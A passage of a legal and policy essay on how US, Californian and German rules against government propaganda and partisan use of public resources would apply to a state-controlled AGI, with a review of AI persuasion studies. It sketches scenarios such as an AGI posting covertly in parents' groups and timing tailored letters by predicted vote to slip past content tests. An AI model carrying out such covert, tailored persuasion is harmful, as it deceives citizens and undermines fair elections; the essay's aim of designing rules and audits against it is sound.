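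The 2005 statute covers news stories, but much of what an AI system writes is not a news story. Suppose a state-controlled AGI joins parents' groups online in 300 towns under ordinary-sounding names. It posts only true statements: the tutoring is free, the deadline is Friday, and the new law pays for it. These posts are probably not "news stories", so the older disagreement between the Justice Department and GAO would apply to them. They are lawful under the Department's reasoning because they advocate nothing, but they are covert propaganda under GAO's because the parents think they are hearing from other parents.

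GAO's view is better for AI, mainly because an author can influence readers so much by choosing among true facts. The Congressional Research Service's 2005 report *Public Relations and Propaganda* gives a made-up example in which an official could say that lightning kills 5,000 people a year, or that each person's risk is one two-hundredth of one per cent. Both are true in a population of 100 million, but the first might keep people indoors. An AGI could choose the version most likely to move each reader. The Justice Department conceded that selective facts can amount to advocacy, but its test would require somebody to judge the selection in every message, while GAO's only requires an auditor to check for a label.

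The label has to identify the government as the source, but it need not disclose that a machine did the writing. In GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services--Contract with Maggie Gallagher* (2005), a newspaper columnist had helped draft an article published under a senior official's name. GAO did not object, because readers could see the article came from the department. By the same logic, an official may sign an article that an AI system drafted. The Education Department's contract with another commentator, Armstrong Williams, was unlawful because the department paid him to praise its school law publicly and did not require him to disclose the payment.

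A government would most likely hide AI-written text by publishing it through outside authors. GAO (1987) found that the State Department had worked with a paid consultant, a history professor, on a newspaper article supporting its policy in Central America. The newspaper described the author only as a professor and former air force officer. Protect Democracy describes a 2015 case in which the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a social media message for its supporters to post, and the posts did not mention that the agency had written it. An AGI could write a different message for each supporter, so readers would not even see the same wording repeated.

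### Mixed purposes

A label does not address partisan content, and the word "purely" makes the ban on such content very weak. For example, the Medicare flyer went to every Medicare beneficiary in a presidential election year, at an estimated cost of $10 million for printing and postage. It said the new law "preserves and strengthens" Medicare but did not mention that the new discount cards could cost up to $30 a year, or that people who enrolled late for the drug benefit would pay a penalty. GAO noted all this and still found the flyer lawful, because the department had a duty to inform beneficiaries and GAO overrides an agency's justification only when it is "so palpably erroneous as to be unreasonable".

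GAO was just as lenient when the other party held the White House. GAO's *Use of Appropriated Funds for Medicare Brochure* (2010) examined a brochure about President Obama's health care law. The brochure suggested that the law would increase the number of primary care providers, when the law only created incentives for an increase. GAO pointed out the overstatement but found no violation.

This leniency makes sense, because a ban on everything with political content would stop a government from explaining and defending its policies, and voters need to hear that defence in order to judge it. But the standard works only if partisan projects are hard to justify in official terms, and an AGI can supply a plausible official reason for almost anything. For example, it could recast the question of where an announcement would win votes as one of where public awareness of the programme is lowest,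 and write a two-page justification.

Recent disputes have concerned the same word. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the housing department's website displayed the message "The Radical Left in Congress shut down the government", according to Axios' *Trump admin uses government sites to blame Democrats for shutdown* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats* quoted the housing secretary, Scott Turner, who replied that the message was "not about propaganda" and simply told Americans what was going on. Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, asked GAO to investigate the Education Department over automatic replies from staff email accounts that blamed one party and credited the other. Newhouse (2026), in *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*, reported that the Office of Special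 Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act, decided not to discipline agencies over the shutdown messages but warned them about "derogatory" language.

Turner's defence has some force under the "purely" test, because a notice that the government has closed has an official function. It has much less force under GAO's 2005 question of what use the agency had for the particular item. In another example, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained in a letter about an airport video that blamed long queues on the "ongoing Democrat shutdown". Travellers need to know that the queues are long and may want to know that a shutdown is the cause, but naming the party does not help them travel.

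An AI system could apply this test by deleting the partisan phrase and checking whether the message still served its official purpose. This works for service notices but works badly for a speech defending a budget, because the speech's official purpose is to argue for the policy. A strict system would cut "preserves and strengthens" along with everything else that made the case for it.

### Whose reading the system follows

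GAO cannot make the executive branch obey its opinions. In March 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department and the White House budget office told agencies that the Justice Department's interpretation of spending law was controlling and that they need not follow GAO's. GAO and the executive still disagree, now over much larger sums. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) describes GAO's objection to President Trump's plan to cancel $810 million for health, education and other programmes.

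An agency that spends money on forbidden publicity also breaks the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits spending money that Congress has not provided. Protect Democracy lists the consequences: a mandatory report to the president and Congress, discipline up to removal from office, and, for deliberate violations, a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and no agency routinely monitors government publicity. GAO usually gets involved after a member of Congress hears about a problem and asks for an opinion.

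Because of this disagreement, a developer's instruction to follow federal spending law would not always settle what an AI system should do. In the summer of 2004, a system that followed GAO's opinions would have refused to make an unlabelled Medicare video, while one that followed the Justice Department's would have made it. If the executive branch writes the instructions, the system will probably follow the reading of that branch's own lawyers. Congress can prevent this by putting the exact rule into the spending law, as it did for news stories in 2005.

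### What to count instead of money

GAO's decisions do not treat small sums consistently. Protect Democracy cites GAO's advice on similar spending bans that there is no minimum amount, so even a "like" or a repost on social media counts. GAO's *Application of an Appropriations Act Prohibition and the Antideficiency Act* (2026) applied another spending ban just as strictly, finding that the Department of Homeland Security had unlawfully spent funds the moment its secretary signed the charter of a new board. But in the Education case, it helped the department that one message had cost almost nothing. In 1987, GAO did not try to recover the State Department's money, because nobody could separate the cost of the covert work from that of the routine work.

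The 1987 decision contains a more worrying argument, about a separate law against lobbying Congress with public money. The State Department had given information to a private group that lobbied for the department's policy. GAO reasoned that if the information was already available inside the department, handing it over required no spending and broke no law. Under that reasoning, a government with an AGI could give such a group nearly any information, because the information would already be available.

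The cost of government publicity was hard to measure even before AI. The Congressional Research Service describes an ordinary press release that takes one employee an hour, two editors 45 minutes each, and about seven other people less time, and asks which of these hours should count. Its only firm figure was $88 million in public relations contracts for 2004, which excluded all the work agencies did themselves. An AGI would bring much of the contracted work inside the government and remove most of the staff hours, so both measures would fall while the amount of publicity rose.

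A rule for a state-controlled AGI could instead count the things that make the system valuable to a campaign.

Computing time is the easiest to measure, because operators already record it. Even under a flat-fee contract, it is a good measure of bulk work, such as writing forty million personal letters, but not of strategic advice, because answering a question about which ten districts to visit may take a few seconds.

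A governing party can gain an advantage from a model that only the government can use. Suppose a party strategist uses an unreleased government model for ten minutes to prepare for a televised debate. The strategist uses no government files and little computing time, but the opposing candidate cannot buy the same help. A rule could treat any campaign use of such a model, however brief, as a use of public resources. The party could still pay for models that anyone can buy.

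Government data needs its own rule, because copying data does not use it up and the harm may occur outside government. Suppose an adviser asks the system for a list of 200,000 households that recently lost a benefit, then takes the list to party headquarters. The query costs a few cents, and the party calls the households from its own phones. The rule would have to cover the list, the files behind it, and any summary, score or prediction that the system derives from nonpublic data.

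Computing time, restricted models and government data probably need different thresholds. An official who has an ordinary office assistant fix a typo in a party speech has technically used public computing time, but reporting every such case would make the serious ones hard to find. A small allowance for computing time would therefore do little harm. The same allowance for restricted models or government data would be a mistake, because one short answer that draws on either could help a campaign more than a month of routine drafting.

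## Informing the public versus campaigning: tests of content and timing

Writing forty million letters about a new benefit takes about the same computing time whether the letters inform people or campaign for the government. A rule therefore needs a way to classify messages as well as count resources. California's courts have worked on this problem since the 1920s, mostly in disputes about ballot measures, in which voters decide directly on a tax, a bond or a law. A city often has both a duty to explain such a measure and a strong interest in the result, so its leaflets can be hard to classify.

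### Three groups of activity in California

In June 1974, Californians approved a $250 million bond issue for parks. The day before the vote, a taxpayer, Sam Stanson, sued the director of the state parks department, William Penn Mott, for spending more than $5,000 of public money to promote it. According to the complaint, Mott had three staff members working on the measure, and the department paid for speaking trips and sent out material from a private group campaigning for the bonds. In *Stanson v. Mott*, Tobriner (1976) wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that an agency may not spend public funds to promote one side in an election unless the legislature has clearly authorised it. The department could still give the public a fair presentation of the facts.

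Mott's lawyers compared the promotion to lobbying, since departments often spend public money arguing for bills in the legislature. Tobriner answered that legislative hearings exist so that interested parties, including agencies, can argue about a proposal, whereas the constitution leaves elections to the voters' free choice. He added that the money belongs equally to people on both sides. He relied partly on a 1953 New Jersey case about an 18-page school board booklet. Most of the booklet was factual, but three pages said "Vote Yes" and another warned of what would happen if voters did not. The New Jersey court held that those few pages put the whole expenditure in doubt. GAO took nearly the opposite view of the Education Department's media analysis, finding that one partisan item out of 23 cost too little to matter.

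*Stanson* sorts publicly funded activity into three groups, which the Supreme Court of California restated in *Vargas v. City of Salinas* in 2009. Bumper stickers, posters, and television and radio spots are always campaigning, and so is handing out leaflets that private campaigners wrote. An agency is informing the public when it presents the facts fairly to a citizen who asks or, on request, sends an employee to explain its view to an organisation. Whether any other activity counts as campaigning depends on "the style, tenor and timing of the publication".

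The court gave the example of a full-page newspaper advertisement that school trustees in Madera took out the day before a vote in 1960. It announced a "classroom emergency" in large letters and listed reasons the district needed money. It never asked anyone to vote yes, but the state attorney general concluded that the trustees could not pay for it with public money.

Accurate, restrained material can still be campaigning. In 1982, about a month before voters were to decide whether six state supreme court justices should keep their seats, the State Bar of California sent local lawyers' associations an "educational packet". It contained a restrained speech on judicial independence, statistics on crime and convictions, and a form letter to groups that might host a speaker. In *Keller v. State Bar* (1989), which the US Supreme Court later reversed on other grounds, the California court accepted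 that the packet was basically factual but held that it was still campaigning, because a state election committee sends its local branches the same kind of material. By this reasoning, a state-controlled AGI that supplied friendly groups with accurate talking points shortly before a vote would be campaigning too.

### Why explicit appeals are too narrow a test

*Vargas* arose from Measure O, a proposal by a group of Salinas residents to halve the city's tax on utility bills immediately and abolish it later. The tax raised about $8 million a year, or 13 per cent of the general budget. In July 2002, four months before the vote, the city council formally decided which services it would cut if the measure passed. The city published the list on its website, left a one-page summary in libraries and at city hall, and described the cuts in the quarterly newsletter it mailed to every resident. Supporters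 of the measure sued, and in November the measure lost.

A lower court had ruled for the city because none of this material "expressly advocated" a vote. Under that standard, which comes from campaign finance law, a message counts as campaigning only if it uses words such as "vote for" or "defeat", or otherwise unambiguously urges a particular result. The state supreme court rejected the standard, giving the hypothetical example of large city billboards that said six recreation centres, the municipal pool and two libraries would close if Measure O passed. These would make no explicit appeal, and a voter who thought the pool was a waste of money might even welcome the news. But the court thought it would "defy common sense" to say that the city had not campaigned.

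The court also had a real example from Cary, North Carolina. The town set aside $200,000 for print, radio and television messages on the merits of "managed growth", to run during a town council election fought over that policy. No incumbent was running and the advertisements did not need to name anyone, but a court stopped the spending because the campaign implicitly promoted the candidates who agreed with the council.

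The city of Salinas still won, for three reasons. Its material mostly reported past and present facts, such as the history of the tax and the council's vote. It avoided argumentative language and did not tell people how to vote. The city also distributed it through its usual channels. The newsletter was a regular edition, not a special election issue, and also included articles on highway improvements and a quiz about local birds. The court contrasted it with a newsletter from the New York governor's economic development office, sent before the 1992 presidential election, which accused Republicans of "distortions and half-truths" about welfare.

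The supporters of Measure O had complained that the city left out their side. The court replied that a council obviously has an opinion about a proposal it declines to adopt and sends to the voters, and may state that opinion. The danger is a campaign funded by the treasury. This limit on neutrality is sensible, and it suits an AI system that has to explain a government's position when asked.

A more serious complaint in the case was that the council had chosen to cut popular services in order to frighten voters. The court answered that the council had the authority to choose the cuts, and that voters could replace the council. That reasoning leaves a large gap when a council can use an AGI. An adviser could ask the system announcing which eight cuts would turn the most voters against the measure. The council could adopt those eight, and the newsletter could report them in neutral language.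 The newsletter would pass a content test because the persuasion happened earlier, in the choice of cuts, and only a review of the adviser's request would detect it.

### The four factors in the regulation

The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, later wrote the court's test into a regulation, *Payments by State or Local Agencies for a Campaign Related Communication*, which covers candidates as well as ballot measures. An agency's payment for a message counts as campaign spending if the message expressly advocates a result, or if the whole message, read in its setting, "unambiguously urges" one. A message urges a result in this sense if it is clearly campaign material, such as a billboard or television spot, or if its style, tenor and timing make it reasonable to call it campaign material and it "is not a fair presentation of facts serving only an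 informational purpose".

For style, tenor and timing, the regulation lists four factors, though others may count:

- whether the money came from a special appropriation related to the measure
- whether the message fits the agency's normal pattern of communication
- whether it matches the style of the agency's other messages
- whether it uses inflammatory or argumentative language

An AGI could satisfy all four factors and still campaign. Its funding would come from the general IT budget, and it could copy the agency's style exactly and avoid any wording a lawyer might object to. The factor about normal patterns offers more protection at first, because a sudden flood of personal letters in October would stand out. But a government that planned ahead could start sending every household a personal letter each month two years before the election, so that the letters were the normal pattern by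 the time the campaign began.

The regulation's list of costs suits AI better. Besides printing and postage, an agency must count indirect costs, including polling, research, and "computer usage, software, or programming". A regulator could therefore count the hours an AGI spent testing draft messages, even if the agency sent only one of them.

One exception covers an agency's internal evaluation of a measure, if the agency gives it to a member of the public who asks for it. *Stanson* likewise treats a fair answer to a citizen's question as plainly informational. Both rely on requests being few, because somebody has to be curious enough to write in and an employee has to find time to answer. A public chatbot could answer two million people in a week, and it could also prompt the question by ending a conversation about a parking permit with "Would you like to know how Measure O would affect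 your street?" An exception for requests should therefore cover only questions that citizens raise without prompting.

Under the California test, it is harder for a judge to decide which government messages to examine in an election for office than in a vote on a ballot measure. A judge can easily tell which of the city's messages are about Measure O. In a general election, the governing party is running on its whole record, and nearly every message about schools, roads or pensions bears on that record. The judge would therefore have to examine the style, tenor and timing of almost everything the government published.

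### German rules on timing and the resources of office

Germany has dealt with general elections more directly. Its Federal Constitutional Court set out the basic rules in March 1977, in a case about government publicity during election campaigns. *Staatliche Mittel im Wahlkampf* (2019), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), quotes and explains these rules.

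A German government may use public money to describe its plans and achievements if the information is factual, objective and within the government's own responsibilities. It may not advertise for a party, openly or covertly. The ban applies especially to measures suited to influencing the campaign, whether or not anyone intended it ("gewollt oder ungewollt"). The rule is therefore closer to an effect test than a purpose test, and could cover an AI system that favours wavering voters without being asked to.

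One sign that a government is campaigning rather than informing the public is that a brochure's advertising style clearly outweighs its information. Another is that official advertisements and brochures accumulate before an election without meeting a real need for information. This second sign is unusual because it applies to a group of publications, each of which might be acceptable on its own.

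As an election approaches, even a sober report on the government's achievements can become unlawful if the government publishes it at considerable expense and in large numbers. In the pre-election period, the court requires extreme restraint and forbids government publicity altogether. It set no exact start for this period but suggested as a guide the day the Federal President sets the election date, usually about six months before the vote. The government may still publish information that an urgent event makes necessary, such as a flood warning, if it gives no party an advantage.

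Such a period of silence is worth including in a rule because an AI system can follow a calendar far more reliably than it can judge tone. But it does not stop anyone from preparing messages in advance. A concurring opinion in *Vargas* describes how a transport authority in Santa Barbara County hired a consultant to find out which arguments for a sales tax voters liked best. A California appeals court allowed this in 2008, largely because the measure was not yet on the ballot. An AGI could test ten thousand arguments and send the most popular ones the day before the period began. The restriction would have to cover this preparation as well as the sending.

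Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) later held in *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 27. Februar 2018* (2018) that the state must also be neutral between parties outside election campaigns. Johanna Wanka, then education minister, had issued a press release calling for a "red card" for the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), which was planning a demonstration. The release carried the ministry's logo and the federal eagle. The court held that a government may answer criticism of its policies factually but has no right to respond with insults.

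The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 15 June 2022* (2022) gives the fullest statement of the current test. A minister who takes a party's side breaks the rule if the statement uses resources that come with the office or recognisably refers to the office to gain credibility or weight. The court looks for signs such as an official website, state symbols, government premises, or other resources that only office-holders have, and judges them as a "mature and understanding citizen" would. A minister may still speak at a party convention, because the audience there sees the minister as a party politician.

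The case concerned Chancellor Angela Merkel. In February 2020 the parliament of the state of Thuringia elected a new head of government, apparently with votes from the AfD and help from members of Merkel's own party, the CDU. The next day, at a press conference in Pretoria with South Africa's president, Merkel called this "unforgivable" and said the result had to be undone. The government put a transcript on its websites. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Statement by Federal Chancellor Merkel on the election of the Minister-President* (2022), a press release on the judgment, explains that Merkel could have made clear she was speaking as a party politician, but did not.

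The government argued that the remarks had protected the stability of its coalition and Germany's reputation abroad. The court accepted both as possible justifications and gave chancellors wide discretion in pursuing them. But it required a chancellor to show plausibly that the interest was at risk, and Merkel's own assessment was not enough. The CDU's chair had already condemned the vote, and the coalition partners had agreed to meet. The same requirement would be useful for an AGI. An official seeking an exception would have to record what was at risk and why the message was necessary, not just call the matter urgent.

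Publishing the transcript was a separate violation. The government said it had a duty to document its work, but the court held that this duty did not extend to unlawful statements. The Federal Constitutional Court's earlier ruling, *The publication of an interview on the website of the Federal Ministry* (2020), concerns an interview in which the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, attacked the AfD. The interview itself was lawful as ordinary political debate, but the ministry broke the rule by posting it on its website. An AGI that ran a ministry's website and automatically posted every interview the minister gave would repeat this violation whenever he or she attacked a party, even if nobody had decided to publish the attack.

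The test also applies to AI-written speeches. A minister might use a government-only model to write an attack on the opposition, then deliver it at a party convention. Such a speech is normally acceptable because the setting is partisan, but this one probably breaks the rule because only office-holders can use the model.

Five judges supported the Merkel decision and three did not. Justice Astrid Wallrabenstein argued in her dissent that citizens know a chancellor is also a party politician and expect neutrality only from the administration. In her view, the court should have separated administering from governing, which is openly partisan. Some commentators were harsher. *Rechtsprechung und Literatur zum Thema „Neutralitätsgebot“ bzw. Chancengleichheit der Parteien* (Hufen, 2026), an annotated list of cases and commentary, summarises a newspaper critique by Patrick Bahners, who argued that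 a cabinet is also the executive committee of the parties behind it and that the ruling could take the politics out of government. The court still allows ministers to defend their policies and refute attacks, provided they stay factual.

The dissent has a point about chancellors, since a rule that makes a head of government pretend to have no party seems artificial. But it implies a stricter rule for AI than it may appear to, because a system that answers letters, runs websites and sends notices does administrative work, where even Wallrabenstein would demand accuracy, objectivity and restraint. A country could let its ministers speak as partisans and still require the state's AGI to be neutral.

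### The US shutdown messages of 2025

The Education Department used automatic email replies to blame Democrats for the October 2025 shutdown. These replies are a good test of these rules because the department had already written a neutral version.

NPR's Cory Turner (2025) reports in *Judge says Education Dept. partisan out-of-office emails violated First Amendment* that, before the shutdown, the department told its staff to set up an automatic reply and offered them wording. It said that they could not respond because of a lapse in appropriations and would do so once funding resumed. On the first day of the shutdown, the deputy chief of staff for operations replaced the employees' messages with one saying that the House had passed "a clean continuing resolution" and that, "unfortunately", Democratic senators were blocking it. The new message was in the first person, as if each employee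 had written it, and several employees told NPR that nobody had warned them.

A department spokeswoman, Madi Biedermann, defended the message by asking, "Where's the lie?" The House had in fact passed a bill, and Democrats in the Senate were withholding the votes it needed. The department could also argue that the message was not political activity under the Hatch Act, because it concerned a dispute over a spending bill, did not mention voting, and came 13 months before the midterm elections. White House press secretaries blame the other party for votes in Congress almost daily, which would be illegal if such blame were enough to violate the law.

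These arguments are reasonable when applied to a press conference but much weaker when applied to an automatic reply. People could already learn from the neutral wording that they would get no answer yet and roughly when to expect one. The replacement added only who was to blame, and the most natural reason for adding that was to make readers think worse of a party. The replacement named no candidate, but this is a weak defense because the Act also covers parties. Still, the Office of Special Counsel's decision not to discipline agencies left the question unsettled.

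The California factors weigh against the email. It departed from the department's usual pattern, as the discarded wording shows, and "unfortunately" and "clean" are argumentative. The timing is less incriminating, since no national election was near. In Germany, using official email accounts to criticise a party would have been a problem from the start. The department might have argued that it was factually explaining a lapse in its own services. That defence would be stronger for a sentence saying that the Senate had not passed the bill, and very weak for the housing department's banner about the "Radical Left". Courts in neither country would have decided the matter solely on whether the statements were true, because a government can campaign with true statements.

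On 7 November 2025, Judge Christopher Cooper ruled against the Education Department in a case brought by the American Federation of Government Employees, a union. He ordered the department to restore the union members' own messages immediately or, if it could not, to remove the partisan language from every employee's account. Cooper noted that nonpartisanship is the foundation of the civil service, but he based his ruling on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The department had attributed partisan messages to employees who had not agreed to be "a billboard for any given administration's partisan views".

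This reasoning would not help if an AI system had sent the messages. Suppose the department's AI assistant answers all incoming mail during the next shutdown, signs as "the Department of Education's automated assistant", and uses exactly the words that Cooper ordered the department to remove. No employee's name would be on the reply, so the union could not claim that the department had forced anyone to say anything. The same was already true of the website banners in 2025, which were written in the department's name and not in any employee's.

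It may also be unclear who else could sue. Stanson sued as a taxpayer, the residents of Salinas sued as supporters of the measure, and the AfD sued as the party that Merkel had criticised. US federal courts rarely let people challenge government spending just because they pay taxes. A law on state-controlled AGI should therefore say who can sue, and a party attacked in a message is an obvious choice.

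### When every reader gets a different text

Everyone who received the 2025 email got the same text, and any of them could show it to a journalist. An AGI could write a different reply to each person. A headteacher might read about delayed grants and a student about loan payments, while the sentence about Democrats might appear only in replies to people whose letters suggested it would persuade them. An investigator who received a complaint about one reply would not know what the others contained.

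All the tests described so far assume a text that many people read. The California court could compare a newsletter with older ones. If an AGI writes individual letters, there may be no usual style to compare them with, because the style changes with the reader. Timing becomes just as hard to judge, because an AGI can choose a separate day for every household, while a newsletter has a single mailing date that is either close to the election or not.

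Both courts also imagine a typical reader, an "objective observer" in California and a mature citizen in Germany. Such a reader may not see how a letter written for someone else would persuade that person. A sentence saying that the hall on Alder Street will close on weekdays looks like routine information to a judge, but it may be the strongest argument in the election to a mother whose only childcare is there. The system may have chosen the sentence for that reason.

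A variation on the Salinas case shows how lawful notices can together amount to a campaign. A city of 60,000 households is about to vote on repealing a local tax, and the council has announced eight cuts that will follow if the repeal passes. The city normally mails each household one notice per quarter. This time, its AGI writes a separate notice for each household, naming two of the eight cuts, stating what the household would save in tax, and saying where to find the full list. The notices are mildly worded and true, and no household gets more than one.

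The system predicts that 20,000 of these households will vote to keep the tax. Their letters arrive in the same week as their postal ballots and describe the two cuts that would affect them most, such as a cut to the pool where their children swim. Another 20,000 will probably vote for repeal. Their letters arrive ten weeks earlier and describe cuts to services they have never used. The remaining 20,000 are undecided. Two weeks before the vote, each gets a letter describing the cuts most likely to worry that household.

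A judge who read any one of these letters alone would probably find it lawful under *Vargas*, because it gives facts without arguing, is paid for from the ordinary budget, and arrives in the normal quarterly mailing. Together, however, the letters remind one side to vote, give the other side little to react to, and press undecided voters on their weakest points. The real Salinas newsletter did none of this, because every resident got the same front page at about the same time.

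The city could defend mentioning the pool to families who swim there, because a helpful notice tells people about services they use. But by that reasoning, the likely supporters of repeal should also have read about the services they use. The timing is even harder to defend, because nothing about the services explains why a household's expected vote should decide when its letter arrives.

An auditor who read 300 of the letters one at a time might find nothing wrong, but sorting them by mailing date and comparing them with earlier election results in each neighbourhood could make the pattern obvious. This would work even if the system had never stored an explicit prediction of anyone's vote. The German rule against official publications piling up before an election is the nearest existing model, because it also applies to messages as a group. It would need some adaptation, since no single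 household in this example receives many letters.

These checks require a record of every version, including when the system sent it and to whom. Because the records would contain private information, the government could publish the common wording, the number of copies of each version and the mailing dates by district, and let independent auditors see the rest.

Prevention is simpler for letters. In the months before an election, a rule could require each official notice to have one common text, approved in advance by someone outside the governing party's control. The system could fill in the recipient's name, the amount owed, the deadline and the nearest office, and use approved translations and plain-language versions. All copies would go out within the same few days unless a recipient had an individual deadline. Some people would understand a letter written specially for them much better,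 but doing without one seems acceptable for a few months, especially if people can still ask the system to explain the letter.

Those explanations are harder to control, because no common text can answer every question. Auditors could instead ask the system the same question many times while posing as different citizens. A pensioner and a student who ask what a tax repeal would do may reasonably get different examples. But if the examples grow more alarming as the fictional citizen seems less certain how to vote, the system is campaigning, even if each answer alone would count as a fair reply.

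## Political persuasion versus administrative persuasion

Administrative persuasion means persuading people to do something that a public programme needs, such as getting vaccinated, filing a tax return or leaving home during an evacuation. Political persuasion means persuading them to support or oppose a party, a candidate or a contested policy, and a single message can be both administrative and political.

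Suppose a government offers subsidised health insurance, and an election is two months away. Its AGI could send any of the four messages below, all of which are true.

| Message | Purpose test | Effect test | Content test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline reminder: "Enrol by 15 December" | Allows it if the official wants people to enrol | Forbids it if enrolling changes how people vote | Allows it |
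| Savings claim: "The programme lowers your costs" | Allows it on the same condition | Forbids it if either the claim or enrolling changes votes | Allows it if the wording is restrained |
| Credit claim: "This administration lowered your costs" | Probably forbids it, since enrolment rarely depends on who gets the credit | Probably forbids it | Doubtful |
| Repeal warning: "Those who would repeal the programme will raise your costs" | Forbids it, unless defending a policy counts as an official purpose | Probably forbids it | Probably forbids it this close to a vote |

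A content test, which looks at style, tenor and timing, puts the line between permitted and prohibited messages near the credit claim. A purpose test could prohibit any of the four messages, because an official could send even the deadline reminder to win votes. An effect test might prohibit all four. Sances and Clinton analysed nearly 300,000 survey responses on the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and found that the expansion made people 2.2 percentage points less likely to support repealing the law behind it. Enrolling people therefore had some of the effect intended by the repeal warning, without anyone having to send it.

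A more practical test is what a reader could do in response to each message. A reader can act on the deadline reminder by enrolling, and the savings claim gives a reason to do so. The credit claim doesn't help anyone decide whether to enrol. The only useful response to the repeal warning is to vote or to put pressure on someone who will.

This approach is harder to apply when the action itself is controversial. If one party campaigns against a vaccine, a reminder to get vaccinated supports one side of a political argument. But a health service can't stop sending reminders whenever a party objects to them. It can limit its messages to what the law currently offers or requires, and leave the argument about what the law should be to politicians. Under that rule, it could send the reminder but not a message urging people to defend the vaccination law.

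### The argument against relying on one test

The case against using either a purpose test or an effect test alone goes like this:

1. Governments may persuade people.
2. When a government persuades people that a policy is good, some votes move towards the party responsible for it.
3. A rule against moving votes would therefore forbid legitimate work.
4. Nobody can read the purpose of a message from the message alone.
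5. So neither an effect test nor a purpose test is sufficient.

US law broadly supports the first premise. In May 2026, a federal judge cited a 1995 Supreme Court decision for the principle that a government speaking for itself "is entitled to say what it wishes", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. That principle concerns only the limits of the free speech clause, so the Hatch Act, the spending laws and state rules such as *Stanson* still apply.

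A rule that let governments inform people but never persuade them would be a bad one in a hurricane, when officials need to plead with people to leave. A more serious objection to government persuasion is that democracies came to accept it when governments were not especially good at it. Voters could ignore a poster, and few officials had time to argue with them one at a time. The same permission might be unwise for an AGI that can persuade most of the people it argues with.

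### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, comparing AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group had a non-political chat instead.

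Ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters still lost to the AI after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have said in their place.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell when the other side was making things up.

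The last experiment measured an action, which is closer to the goal of administrative persuasion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. A system that can do this could probably also get people to claim benefits they are owed, which is a good reason not to ban government persuasion altogether.

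An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and found that facts worked better than more elaborate techniques. The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to personal information added less than half a point on average. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

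This finding makes a content test less useful. "Give people plenty of facts about the programme" sounds like a good instruction for a public information service, but it's also the most persuasive political instruction the researchers tried. A reviewer looking for inflammatory language might find none. Accuracy checks would catch some of the problem, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that one model's accuracy fell from roughly 80 to 60 per cent when researchers told it to rely on facts.

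It is harder to change people's views of candidates in a well-known contest than their views of policies. Science News also describes experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. Few people changed how they planned to vote. In experiments with the same design, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved roughly ten points towards the candidate they liked less.

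In all of these studies, researchers arranged the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a general-purpose assistant they had built. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used a normal version, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

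The researchers treated a proposed payment of $1,500 a month as if it were on the ballot. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw it raised, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The passages about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more of its arguments but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to recommend it.

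This is less reassuring about a government's chatbot than about commercial ones. People come to a government health insurance chatbot to talk about health insurance, so nearly every conversation gives it a chance to defend the programme. Filling in an application may also take as long as the 14-minute conversations that Hackenburg's team had to pay people to have. And someone who needs the insurance usually has to keep using the government's chatbot even if they dislike it, whereas users of a commercial assistant can switch to another.

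On the other hand, brief political asides might achieve very little even there, and they could damage the service. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found, in an experiment on economic misconceptions, that people were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was politically biased. A service chatbot that praises the governing party may therefore persuade fewer of the other party's voters to enrol. The larger danger is a long, well-informed argument in a conversation the citizen can't easily leave. Its effect would probably fall between 1 and 21 points, though the experiments don't show where in that range.

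### Whether successful policies win votes

The second premise is that persuading people about a policy helps the party responsible for it. Most of the evidence is about policy benefits themselves rather than messages about them, and it is surprisingly mixed.

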